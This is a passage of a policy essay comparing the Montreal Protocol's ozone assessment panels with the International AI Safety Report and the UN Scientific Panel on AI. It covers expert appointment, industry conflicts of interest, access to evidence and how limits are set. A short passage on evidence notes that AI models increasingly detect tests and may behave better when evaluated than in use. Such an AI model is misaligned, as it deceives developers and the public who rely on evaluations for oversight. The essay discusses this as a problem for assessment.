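- the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, whose members, mostly specialists in photobiology and photochemistry, cover what ozone loss does to health and the environment;
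- the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which covers substitutes, costs, production, emissions and requests for exemptions.

TEAP has five technical options committees, which cover foams; fire suppression; methyl bromide; medical uses and chemicals; and refrigeration and air conditioning. More than 150 experts serve on the panel and these committees.

### From a request to a decision

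In addition to the four-yearly assessments, the Parties asked TEAP in 1992 for a yearly account of technical progress (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision IV/13*), and they add questions at nearly every meeting. TEAP's May 2026 progress report, *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), lists about ten reports for that year, each with the decision that called for it. The 1992 decision also encourages the panels' co-chairs to tell the Parties, without being asked, about any development they think deserves notice.

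A small case from 2026 shows the usual route. Canada wanted the Parties to approve a steam plasma arc machine, which destroys old refrigerants with superheated steam. A country may subtract what it destroys from its production figure only if it uses an approved method. Canada sent test data to the Secretariat. TEAP's medical and chemicals committee asked for clarifications, found that the machine had destroyed more than 99.99 per cent of each of four chemicals, and recommended approval for the main CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs. According to the submission, the tests had covered more than 60 compounds, but Canada had supplied no data for the rest, so the committee made no judgement on them.

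In July Canada put a draft decision to the Open-ended Working Group, where governments prepare the yearly Meeting of the Parties. Everyone who spoke supported it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). One delegate's only objection was that many developing countries could not afford the machine without help from the Multilateral Fund. The text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026) follows the committee closely and lists halons and the other groups for which Canada had sent no data as "not determined". The Parties approved the method in November.

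Some requests end less conclusively. In November 2025 the Parties asked TEAP and the Scientific Assessment Panel about HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. Measurements show that far more of it enters the air than governments report. A year later, after receiving the panels' answer, the Parties encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

### The rules for TEAP

The Parties adopted TEAP's present terms of reference in 2012, and the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* reproduces them. Governments nominate the members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years. It can reappoint them if their governments nominate them again. The panel should have 18 to 22 members, about half from developing countries. In May 2026 it had 21, ten of them from developing countries, and most were co-chairs of the five committees.

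Those co-chairs pick the ordinary committee members after consulting TEAP and the experts' own governments. TEAP guides the nominations by publishing a list of the expertise it lacks. In 2026 it sought, among others, someone from Pakistan who knew about recovering halons from scrapped ships.

Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government, company or campaign group, whoever nominated them. A current representative of a Party cannot sit on the panel, but civil servants evidently can, since one of the three co-chairs, Bella Maranion, works for the US Environmental Protection Agency. TEAP can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, and the member can appeal to the Meeting of the Parties. The terms of reference give governments no procedure of their own for removing an expert mid-term over an unwelcome finding, but governments can wait for the expert's term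 to end and then nominate someone else. Nine of the panel's seats were up for renewal at the end of 2026.

Meetings are closed to observers, including delegates and lobbyists, and drafts are confidential. Anyone may submit information, and the experts can hear from them in person if they think it necessary. The experts work by consensus, and their reports must reflect minority views. When a committee finishes a report, TEAP passes it on to the Parties and may add comments, but it can only correct facts and change wording, and only with the agreement of the committee's co-chairs. Closed meetings probably make it easier for an engineer to admit that a rival's product works, but they also prevent outsiders from telling how much bargaining went into a consensus.

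Under its terms of reference, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", and it may not judge the merits of national plans or regulations. It may give technical recommendations when the Parties specifically ask for them. For suggestions that fall between technical and policy advice, the experts write that "parties may wish to consider" an action. In the May 2026 report, they used this phrase to suggest that governments limit the treaty's exemption for fumigating goods with methyl bromide before shipment, because several alternatives work at least as well. That suggestion is very nearly a policy recommendation, although a government can check the technical premise without accepting the advice.

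### Authors, governments and the final text

The Scientific Assessment Panel runs more like a large academic review. The 1989 instructions left the panel's chairs to choose the best-qualified experts, with the widest possible geographic spread. Its co-chairs still choose the authors. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, the current assessment has four co-chairs, from the University of York, the University of Rwanda, NOAA and NASA. Hundreds of scientists help to write and review it, and the authors held their final meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Governments do not vote on the text. The executive summary is now 55 pages long, compared with the ten pages the Parties asked for in 1989.

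Governments elect the IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists who select authors from lists that governments and observer organisations put forward. In the last step, governments accept the authors' long reports as a whole, but their delegates go through the short "summary for policymakers" line by line in a plenary session and must agree on every sentence. The authors are in the room to resist wording that the underlying chapters do not support.

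This gives governments a text that they cannot easily disown later, but some content is lost. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed graphs from the summary on reducing emissions because they grouped countries by income, which bears on who ought to reduce emissions most. The graphs stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

The ozone panels can probably do without line-by-line approval because governments have other chances to influence the outcome. They set the panels' questions in advance and nominate TEAP's experts. A delegate who dislikes a finding can also oppose any decision based on it, often at a meeting in the same year. IPCC reports aren't followed by decisions of this kind, so a government that wants to soften a report's message has to do so in the summary.

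### Experts who work for the industry

The committee that prepared the September 2026 report on HFC-23 shows how far TEAP relies on industry. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22 and some other chemicals. Most of the people who know how much forms and what happens to it work, or used to work, for the companies that make these chemicals.

The September volume, TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026), lists 39 members. One of the three co-chairs works for AGC, a Japanese chemical company, and another for the Zhejiang Chemical Industry Research Institute in China. The other members include employees of Chemours, Solstice, Koura and Orbia, which all make fluorinated chemicals. Five more work for drug companies, because the same committee deals with inhalers. Others are hospital doctors, university researchers and an employee of China's environment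 ministry.

Twelve members are listed as independent experts or consultants. The label describes only their present position. Earlier lists named the French chemical company Arkema as Nick Campbell's employer and 3M as John Owens's.

The conflict-of-interest rules do not try to keep such people out. They define a conflict as a current interest that a reasonable person would think significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions don't count, nor do past jobs that can no longer affect the work. Once a year, every member must disclose relevant jobs, shares, patents, research grants and advice to governments. Members must also disclose any material change within 30 days. The disclosures go on the Secretariat's website. A member may withhold details to protect a commercial secret, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related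 topics.

A member with a conflict of interest can lose the right to decide on the topic, or to discuss it at all, but may still answer colleagues' questions. This is practical for a chemical company's engineer, whose knowledge the committee needs more than their vote. The weak point is enforcement. If consultation fails, the co-chairs can exclude an ordinary committee member, but excluding a member of TEAP requires the agreement of three-quarters of the other members, who must keep working with that person by consensus.

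Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives the industry experts much of the credit for the speed of the phase-out. Their task was to assess what was feasible, but he argues that engineers from competing firms and from their customers also solved problems together in these committees, and so raised the estimate. It helped that their employers had different interests, since a cheap substitute hurts a company that makes CFCs but not an electronics factory that only needs clean circuit boards.

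The halon committee's history supports Parson. Its members helped draft the Parties' 1992 test for "essential" uses. They recommended against the first two requests assessed under it, and the Parties rejected both. No government has nominated a halon use since, though the committee expects that airlines may need to apply in future. This is the committee's own account, from a chapter in which it argues for keeping its present size, but the absence of later requests is easy to check.

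The arrangement is under more strain when most of the industry wants the same thing. European regulators are considering broad restrictions on PFAS, a large family of long-lived fluorine compounds. Most definitions of PFAS include many of the refrigerants now replacing older HFCs. In its May report, TEAP warned that restrictions without suitable exemptions could slow the move away from HFCs and raise overall greenhouse gas emissions. Employees of Chemours and Daikin, which sell such refrigerants, sit on the refrigeration committee.

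When governments asked about PFAS in July, co-chair Ashley Woodcock replied that the panel's advice was "always policy-neutral" and that it had no intention of interfering with anyone's regulations. The Parties had asked for the analysis, and the warning may well be right. Disclosing interests is not much help here, because a committee that excluded everyone with a stake in the answer would lose many of the people who understand the equipment. The other two panels, which have far fewer ties to the industry, provide a better safeguard. They are assessing how these refrigerants break down and how the breakdown products affect the environment.

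### Recommending tonnes and dollars

TEAP comes closest to making policy when it must recommend an amount. The best-known case is methyl bromide, a toxic gas that farmers used to fumigate soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Industrialised countries had to end ordinary use by 2005, but the Parties can exempt "critical" uses. For a use to qualify, the government nominating it must determine that doing without the gas would cause a "significant market disruption" and that growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative that suits the crop and is acceptable for health and the environment.

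Nominations are due by 24 January. The methyl bromide committee publishes its first recommendations in May, governments discuss them in the summer, and the committee revises them after hearing from the nominating governments. The Meeting of the Parties decides at the end of the year.

To recommend a number of tonnes, the committee needs to know how much gas a hectare requires, what share of the fields could switch to something else, and how much extra cost a grower can bear before an alternative stops being "economically feasible". Field trials can determine the dose, but not how much profit a strawberry grower should give up for the ozone layer. The committee also has to reassess a judgement that the rules assign to the nominating government, although TEAP is not supposed to judge national plans.

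This caused a serious quarrel between 2003 and 2005. In its first nomination, in February 2003, the United States asked for 9,921 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005 and 9,445 tonnes for 2006. It had consumed 25,528 tonnes in 1991, the baseline year, so the requests were 39 and 37 per cent of the baseline. Both exceeded the 30 per cent of the baseline that the treaty let it produce or import in 2003 and 2004, before the phase-out.

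The European Union objected, and the Parties could not agree at their yearly meeting in Nairobi in November 2003. They had to hold an extraordinary meeting, the first in the Protocol's history, in Montreal the following March. The compromise let American growers use 8,942 tonnes in 2005, or 35 per cent of the baseline, but capped new production and imports at 7,659 tonnes, or 30 per cent, with the rest to come from stocks. The cap was the previous year's limit, not an agronomist's calculation, and it allowed governments to say that production was not going up.

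In Prague in November 2004, the Parties agreed a supplement that brought the American total for 2005 to 9,553 tonnes, close to the original request. For 2006 they at first allowed 6,898 tonnes and left the rest in dispute. They raised the figure to 8,082 tonnes, or 32 per cent, at a second extraordinary meeting in July 2005.

American officials argued that an alternative could work in trials and still be unavailable to growers. California, for instance, limited how much of the main substitute fumigant anyone could apply in a given area. Brian Gareau is much less sympathetic in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013). He argues that the government used disputes over technical knowledge to protect its strawberry growers' market position. Both accounts can be partly true, since the term "economically feasible" left room for both real local obstacles and lobbying by growers. In 2004 the Parties responded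 by revising the committee's working rules to require it to state and justify the standard assumptions behind its figures.

American exemptions then fell steadily, to 6,749 tonnes in 2007 and 235 tonnes in 2016, the last year the country had any. The last nomination from any government came in 2025. The phase-out took much longer than the schedule implied, but under the yearly review each government had to keep defending its remaining uses while the alternatives improved.

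Countries have similar arguments over TEAP's estimates of what the Multilateral Fund needs. In May 2026 the panel estimated that the fund would need $1.282–1.755 billion for 2027–2029. At the July meeting the United States complained that the panel was estimating the cost of "maximalist" scenarios, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Canada, Japan and the European Union also wanted realistic figures, based on what countries actually consume. China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted the fund to match the needs the panel had identified.

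Part of the dispute arose because the Parties had instructed TEAP to calculate reductions from the treaty baselines instead of actual consumption. The panel conceded that it had made one optimistic assumption, that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it. In November the Parties settled on $695 million, a little over half the low end of the May estimate. A large share of that sum was carried over unspent, which lends some support to the donors' complaint.

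### The 2026 assessment and the cuts

The panels are finishing their latest four-yearly assessments. The Parties chose the areas of focus, including PFAS, in 2023. The scientific report is due at the end of 2026 and also covers how injecting particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone. TEAP and its committees are preparing six reports, and the three panels will combine their findings in a synthesis in 2027.

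TEAP experts do this work unpaid, and some panel members spend up to half their working time on it. In May TEAP reported that many members from industrialised countries could not get funding for travel, that some governments nominated experts without covering their costs, and that some companies no longer gave employees money or time off to attend. Members may not take instructions from their employers, but an employer can still keep an expert from attending by no longer paying for travel. TEAP thought that finding and keeping volunteers was at least as hard as deciding how to organise the committees.

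The Ozone Secretariat's budget is also tight. In July it told governments that its reserves would fall below the required level by 2031 if spending continued as usual and the Parties paid only 75 per cent of their contributions. The Parties therefore agreed to several savings in Kigali in November, according to the Secretariat's summary. They will hold some technical meetings in person less often, shorten the 2027 working group from five days to four as a trial, and have TEAP present its progress report online. They also decided to restructure the medical and chemicals committee.

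TEAP had argued in May against relying too much on online meetings. It wrote that consensus takes mutual trust, which new members in particular find hard to build without meeting their colleagues in person. Online sessions also have to be short because members live in so many time zones.

The foams and methyl bromide committees will now report every two years unless the Parties need something sooner. That may not be often enough for methyl bromide. Although no government asked for an exemption in 2026, the committee had reported in May that surveys were finding the gas in uses that no one had approved or exempted.

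## Scientific panels for AI

Two international groups of experts now assess AI for governments, much as the ozone panels assess chemicals, but neither works for a treaty. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a British summit in 2023 and focuses on the risks of the most capable models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel) dates from 2025 and covers the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

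### The International AI Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. With support from 28 countries and the EU, it commissioned Bengio to report on the state of the science on advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each in time for another international summit.

A team of more than 30 people, most of them at universities and research institutes, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 29 states, the EU, the UN and the OECD then gave feedback, which could only be technical. The 29 states include China but not the United States. Civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also reviewed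 the draft. The writers decided which comments to accept.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The team dropped these subjects in 2026, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel's work, and focused on "emerging risks" at the frontier, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The team also publishes short updates between editions. One of these, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management.

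The UK's AI Security Institute runs the report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide a secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term home for the report. The 2026 edition still depended on the UK-provided secretariat.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

An advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023 recommended a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members accepted both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on the details, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes as an "arduous process".

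The UN General Assembly founded the UN Panel through a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), instructs the Panel to analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add briefs on particular themes. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The mandate excludes military AI, and therefore some of the questions that interest the largest powers most.

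More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN Panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Guterres proposed a list of 40. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote in the Assembly, which approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it, while China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had a managing role at a state-owned bank. The American representative called the UN Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday reports that the United States also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.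 Two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still sit on the UN Panel.

The members first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. Ozone negotiators faced much the same problem in 1987.

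Five days later the report went to the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of at most two days where governments, companies and others discuss AI, but it cannot set rules. Its two co-chairs, who in 2026 were diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, write a summary. The next report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The review will take place in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the UN Panel continues, although the current members' terms run until February 2029.

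### Beside the ozone panels

| | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks the questions | The Parties, at nearly every yearly meeting | Governments set the subject in 2023; the chair and writers choose the details | The General Assembly set a broad subject; the members choose priorities |
| Who appoints the experts | The Parties appoint the technology panel; the science panel's co-chairs choose its authors | Britain commissioned the chair; governments nominate advisers, who do not write | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
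| Who approves the text | The experts | The chair and writers | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| How often they report | Every four years; the technology panel also yearly and on request | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
| What must follow | The Parties must reassess their limits at least every four years | Nothing | A presentation at the Global Dialogue |

The biggest difference is what happens after publication. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol have to reassess their limits, and any of them can propose a decision at the next meeting. There are no AI limits to reassess, and no treaty body has to act on either AI report. UN News (2026) reports that at the July launch, Guterres said what happened next was "up to all of us" and urged governments not to wait.

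This also affects the questions that experts work on. When Canada asked the ozone technology panel to assess a machine for destroying old refrigerants, the panel could give an answer that governments could check and use. The UN Panel had to cover the whole of AI, which it divided into seven domains ranging from economics to child safety. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why. They note that these subjects match the research interests of some of its best-known members. They don't accuse anyone of bad faith, but readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the importance of the subjects or the choice of members. The ozone scientists are less open to this suspicion because governments pick their areas of focus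 for them.

### Who should control the text

In August 2024, while the UN's plans were still open, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argued that no single report could meet every goal. The paper came out of a workshop that Oxford University's AI governance programme held with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It argued that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to draft, but that drafting with governments is slow and may weaken the findings. A report broad enough to interest every country also has less room for technical depth.

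They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate group of academics would report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI and keep full editorial control. The UN could formally request the academics' report and draw on it, but neither report should have to wait for the other, so that a political dispute at the UN could not delay both.

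Pouget and colleagues found no ideal host for the faster report. National AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge, but only a small group of friendly countries had set them up. The OECD had long produced yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely to become an equal partner there. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but often depended on funding for single projects.

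The UN chose a design that the paper had advised against. Its Panel reports every year, and governments take no part in the drafting. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process could dilute the treatment of risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. There are now two yearly reports controlled by experts and none approved by governments. The two reports also share people besides Bengio. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the UN Panel and senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, as it was with the Würzburg models.

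*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes a yearly report that gives governments a say in the text. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write it, drawing on four working groups. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, which could amend the experts' text by a two-thirds majority, or 27 states if all 40 voted. A single state could only add a footnote recording its dissent, whereas in the IPCC it can hold up the report.

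The rule's weakness is that the council would also have to approve the finished report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block it even if they could not change its text. Morse and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which also uses two-thirds votes on important matters. But the Board mainly takes political decisions and approves standards. A vote can settle how governments will respond to a model that helps people make weapons, but it cannot establish whether the model gives that help.

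The proposed rules on experts are stricter than the UN's. The main committee would exclude anyone who works for a company or a government, or earns significant consulting fees from one, but former employees could join. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society. An industry council would comment on drafts.

Others wanted governments to have no influence on the findings. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to give the UN Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, and the resolution gave governments no part in the drafting. But it also left out the rules of procedure, because governments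 could not agree on them. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments adopts such rules, whereas the UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work them out themselves. Britain urged the panel's members to make the rules public.

#### Legitimacy, speed and capture

The case for involving governments is strongest for those with little influence on AI. The UN Panel cites a count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Working on a joint text would give their officials a way to learn the subject and have their concerns included. Attending still costs money, however, and Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that holding the Dialogues in Geneva and New York creates travel and visa barriers for some participants.

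A different voting rule probably would not have brought in the United States. Its main objection was that AI governance is not the UN's business, and giving governments more power over the text would not have addressed that objection.

One weakness of the IPCC model for AI is that an assessment takes five to seven years. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, the best AI score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent by mid-2026. An IPCC-style assessment that began in 2025 would appear in 2030 at the earliest, and much of its evidence would describe models no longer in use. The cycle is long partly because governments must approve the reports, but also, as Oweke notes, because the drafts are thoroughly reviewed, whereas the UN Panel had only four months from its first meeting to its first report.

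Even when governments are kept out of the drafting, experts can still be influenced by companies, donors and UN agencies. According to Oweke, four of the UN Panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. The Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Governments had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN's digital office because UN agencies compete for work on AI, but Tucker and colleagues report that the office houses it.

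The ozone technology panel has far more industry employees than this, but it publishes members' interests and has rules for excluding people from a decision. The UN resolution requires candidates and members to disclose conflicts of interest, but has no provision for anyone else to see the disclosures. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report, and no figures for what each donor had given. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. They want published declarations, a standing conflict-of-interest committee that can exclude members from a topic, and a common fund in place of separate national donations. Publishing the declarations is probably the easiest of these to arrange, because members already have to make them.

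### Would a panel manufacture consensus?

Shortly after the Bletchley summit, *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* argued against any such panel. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes most regulation, published the piece. The article repeats several criticisms of the IPCC: that it overstates risks and understates uncertainty, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. It also suggests that companies might one day need an AI panel's approval before releasing models.

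Neither body has acquired a power of that kind. The IPCC has been accused of pessimism, but Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that it has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Critics on both sides blame the pressure to agree on one text. The objection about this pressure is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to experts working without governments.

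The UN Panel's report gives some support to the concern that consensus can hide disagreement. The members declare "broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point. They describe their mandate as documenting disagreements as well as consensus, but they do not say who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues, who favour regulation and want a strong panel, criticise a "smoothed" consensus in terms that the Competitive Enterprise Institute might also accept.

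In their report, the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI describe AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that this wording, apparently chosen to be neutral, leaves out the people who build the systems, which makes it easier to overlook their responsibility. Salvaggio concedes that elsewhere in the report the members blame most harm on decisions about design and deployment. The definition may still matter more than that passage, because governments often copy definitions into laws.

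Panels can record disagreement in known ways. The ozone technology panel must report minority views. Morse and colleagues propose that the experts include every credible position. The Safety Report's interim edition carried a short dissent from Ireland's adviser, who found its general tone "excessively negative". These methods take little effort, and readers learn more from a named dissent than from a general disclaimer.

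A scientific panel on AI would also need to treat different questions differently. The Würzburg modellers could state a range for ozone loss by comparing their models. No comparable calculation exists for the chance that people will lose control of an AI system, so a single agreed estimate would mostly reflect who was on the panel. But experiments can largely settle whether models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

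Experts can also overstep when they speak outside the report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as saying at the launch that the risks of the present course are "too high". Governments should decide how much risk is too much, and a sceptical government could use the remark to dismiss the findings.

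### Evidence that companies hold

The other main objection is that the experts cannot get the best evidence. The UN Panel acknowledges much of this. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Private firms made 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define the thresholds themselves, and nobody outside verifies them to a common standard.

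Like AI developers, CFC manufacturers knew more about their products than anyone else, but any laboratory with the right instruments could measure CFCs in the air. Outside researchers can test an AI model once it is on the market, but they can't test one that a company uses only internally, or see most records of how people use a model. Some methods also require access to a model's internal activity, which for a proprietary model needs the developer's permission. For example, researchers can train a small program to judge from that activity whether the model is being honest.

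Full access to test results would not entirely solve the problem, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Unlike a refrigerant, which has the same properties whether or not chemists are measuring it, a model may behave better in tests than in use, and the results can then mislead its developer as well as the public.

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel's report has a good way yet to obtain and check developers' evidence. Pouget and colleagues noted that the interim Safety Report relied entirely on published sources and had no way to use confidential ones. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, but commenting on a draft does not oblige a company to reveal anything. Tucker and colleagues write that the UN Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but bases many of its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close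 to them. The Panel can hardly avoid this evidence because there is little else. But it could state, for each important finding, who ran the test and whether anyone independent repeated it.

Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies give their data to a trusted intermediary, such as a national AI safety institute, which would remove commercial secrets, combine the figures across companies and pass the result to the scientists. The scientists would see less detail but might cover more of the industry. Laws could require companies to report, or protect those that report honestly from legal consequences. The United Nations University (2025) likewise recommends that scientific bodies use private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

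A purely voluntary arrangement would probably miss the most important evidence. Companies have a reason to share good results and delay bad ones, and the experts would not know what was missing. Under the Montreal Protocol, a user that wants an exemption has to justify it with data, so a user that withholds information risks being refused. AI companies don't have this incentive to disclose, because they need nothing from either of the AI panels.

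### A technology panel for AI

Both AI reports mostly describe a problem and its consequences, as the Scientific and Environmental Effects panels do for ozone. TEAP, the ozone technology panel, instead assesses substitutes and their cost for each use.

An AI panel of this kind would also consider each use of AI separately. It might ask where a system built for one task could replace a general-purpose model. For example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and a program that reads eye scans does not need to write code. For uses that do need a general model, the panel could compare safeguards: how much misuse each one prevents, how many legitimate requests it blocks, how much computing power it takes and whether a small company could afford it. If governments ever restricted a class of models, the panel could also assess requests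 for exemptions, such as one from a laboratory that had no other way to do its research.

Nobody seems to have proposed a standing panel with this job. Morse and colleagues propose four working groups, which would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and the UN's development goals. The group on risks would study how other industries manage risk, but its proposed mandate doesn't mention the cost of safer alternatives. The Safety Report comes closer. It has chapters on safeguards and open-weight models (models that anyone can download), in addition to the 2025 update.

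The UN Panel has also published a comparison, similar to TEAP's work, of four ways to develop and release a model, from fully proprietary to fully open. Outsiders have no control over a fully proprietary model, and its developer is most able to prevent misuse, though this ability is "currently insufficient". With the three more open kinds, outsiders have medium to maximum control, and the developer can do almost nothing about misuse. A technology panel would also estimate what each option costs and who pays.

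Assessing safeguards and substitutes would be harder for AI than for chemicals. There is no agreed measure, comparable to ozone-depleting potential, of how much danger an AI safeguard removes. A refrigerant is used for one purpose, but people value a general-purpose model because it can do thousands of tasks, so a substitute that matches it on one task may still be a poor replacement. Prices and capabilities also change so quickly that a cost estimate could be out of date within a year.

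The lack of a limit on AI may be an even larger obstacle. The Parties set up the technology panel after they had agreed to cut CFCs, and companies sent engineers because their products were already restricted. Without a limit on AI, a panel has no deadline against which to judge what is feasible, and developers have little reason to lend their best people. Buyers of AI, such as hospitals and banks, might be more willing, since they may be glad to learn that a cheaper and more predictable system would meet their needs.

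Technical work can start before a treaty, as it did with the Group of Scientific Experts. A technology panel for AI could begin this way if governments asked and paid it to compare a few safeguards under the same test conditions.

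## How panel findings become binding limits

An ozone panel's findings are not binding, so governments have to turn them into numerical limits that a factory manager or customs officer can apply. The Montreal Protocol provides a common unit for those limits and an unusually quick way to change them.

### One unit for many chemicals

The limits apply to a country's "calculated level" for a group of chemicals. Officials multiply the tonnage of each chemical in the group by its ozone-depleting potential and add up the results:

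calculated level = (tonnes of A × potential of A) + (tonnes of B × potential of B) + …

Suppose a country used 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with an ozone-depletion potential of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8, in the base year. Its calculated level is 100 + 40 = 140 weighted tonnes, and a 50 per cent cut leaves 70. The country can use 70 tonnes of CFC-11 alone, 87.5 tonnes of CFC-113 alone, or any mix that adds up to 70 weighted tonnes. If its electronics factories still need CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, it can keep all 50 tonnes and cut CFC-11 to 30, perhaps by no longer using it in foams.

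Because of the weighted basket, negotiators didn't have to argue over each chemical separately. It also made the cuts cheaper, because each country could start with the uses that were easiest to replace. But a country can't use cuts in one group to offset increases in another. The five original CFCs are in one group and the three halons in another, so giving up CFC-11 doesn't entitle a country to extra halon.

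The weights are part of the treaty, so they stay the same until the Parties change them, even if scientists revise their estimates. In 1995 the Parties lowered the weight for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. This didn't change the required percentage cuts, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group, so the baseline and the limit shrank together. In a group of several chemicals, a new weight would help some countries and hurt others, so governments have a reason to keep slightly outdated weights.

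### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the limits or weights for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the steps:

1. The panels deliver an assessment, which the Parties must use as the basis for any change.
2. The Secretariat sends proposals to all Parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider them.
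3. The Parties make every effort to reach consensus. As a last resort they can vote, and a proposal then needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN, which keeps the official text, notifies the Parties. Six months later the change binds all of them, including any that opposed it.

The Parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Most of the changes they agreed on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). The process took about eight months in each case, which is very fast for treaty law. A government that dislikes an adjustment can legally avoid it only by leaving the Protocol. DeSombre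 (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, finds it "astonishing" that scholars have written so little about this procedure.

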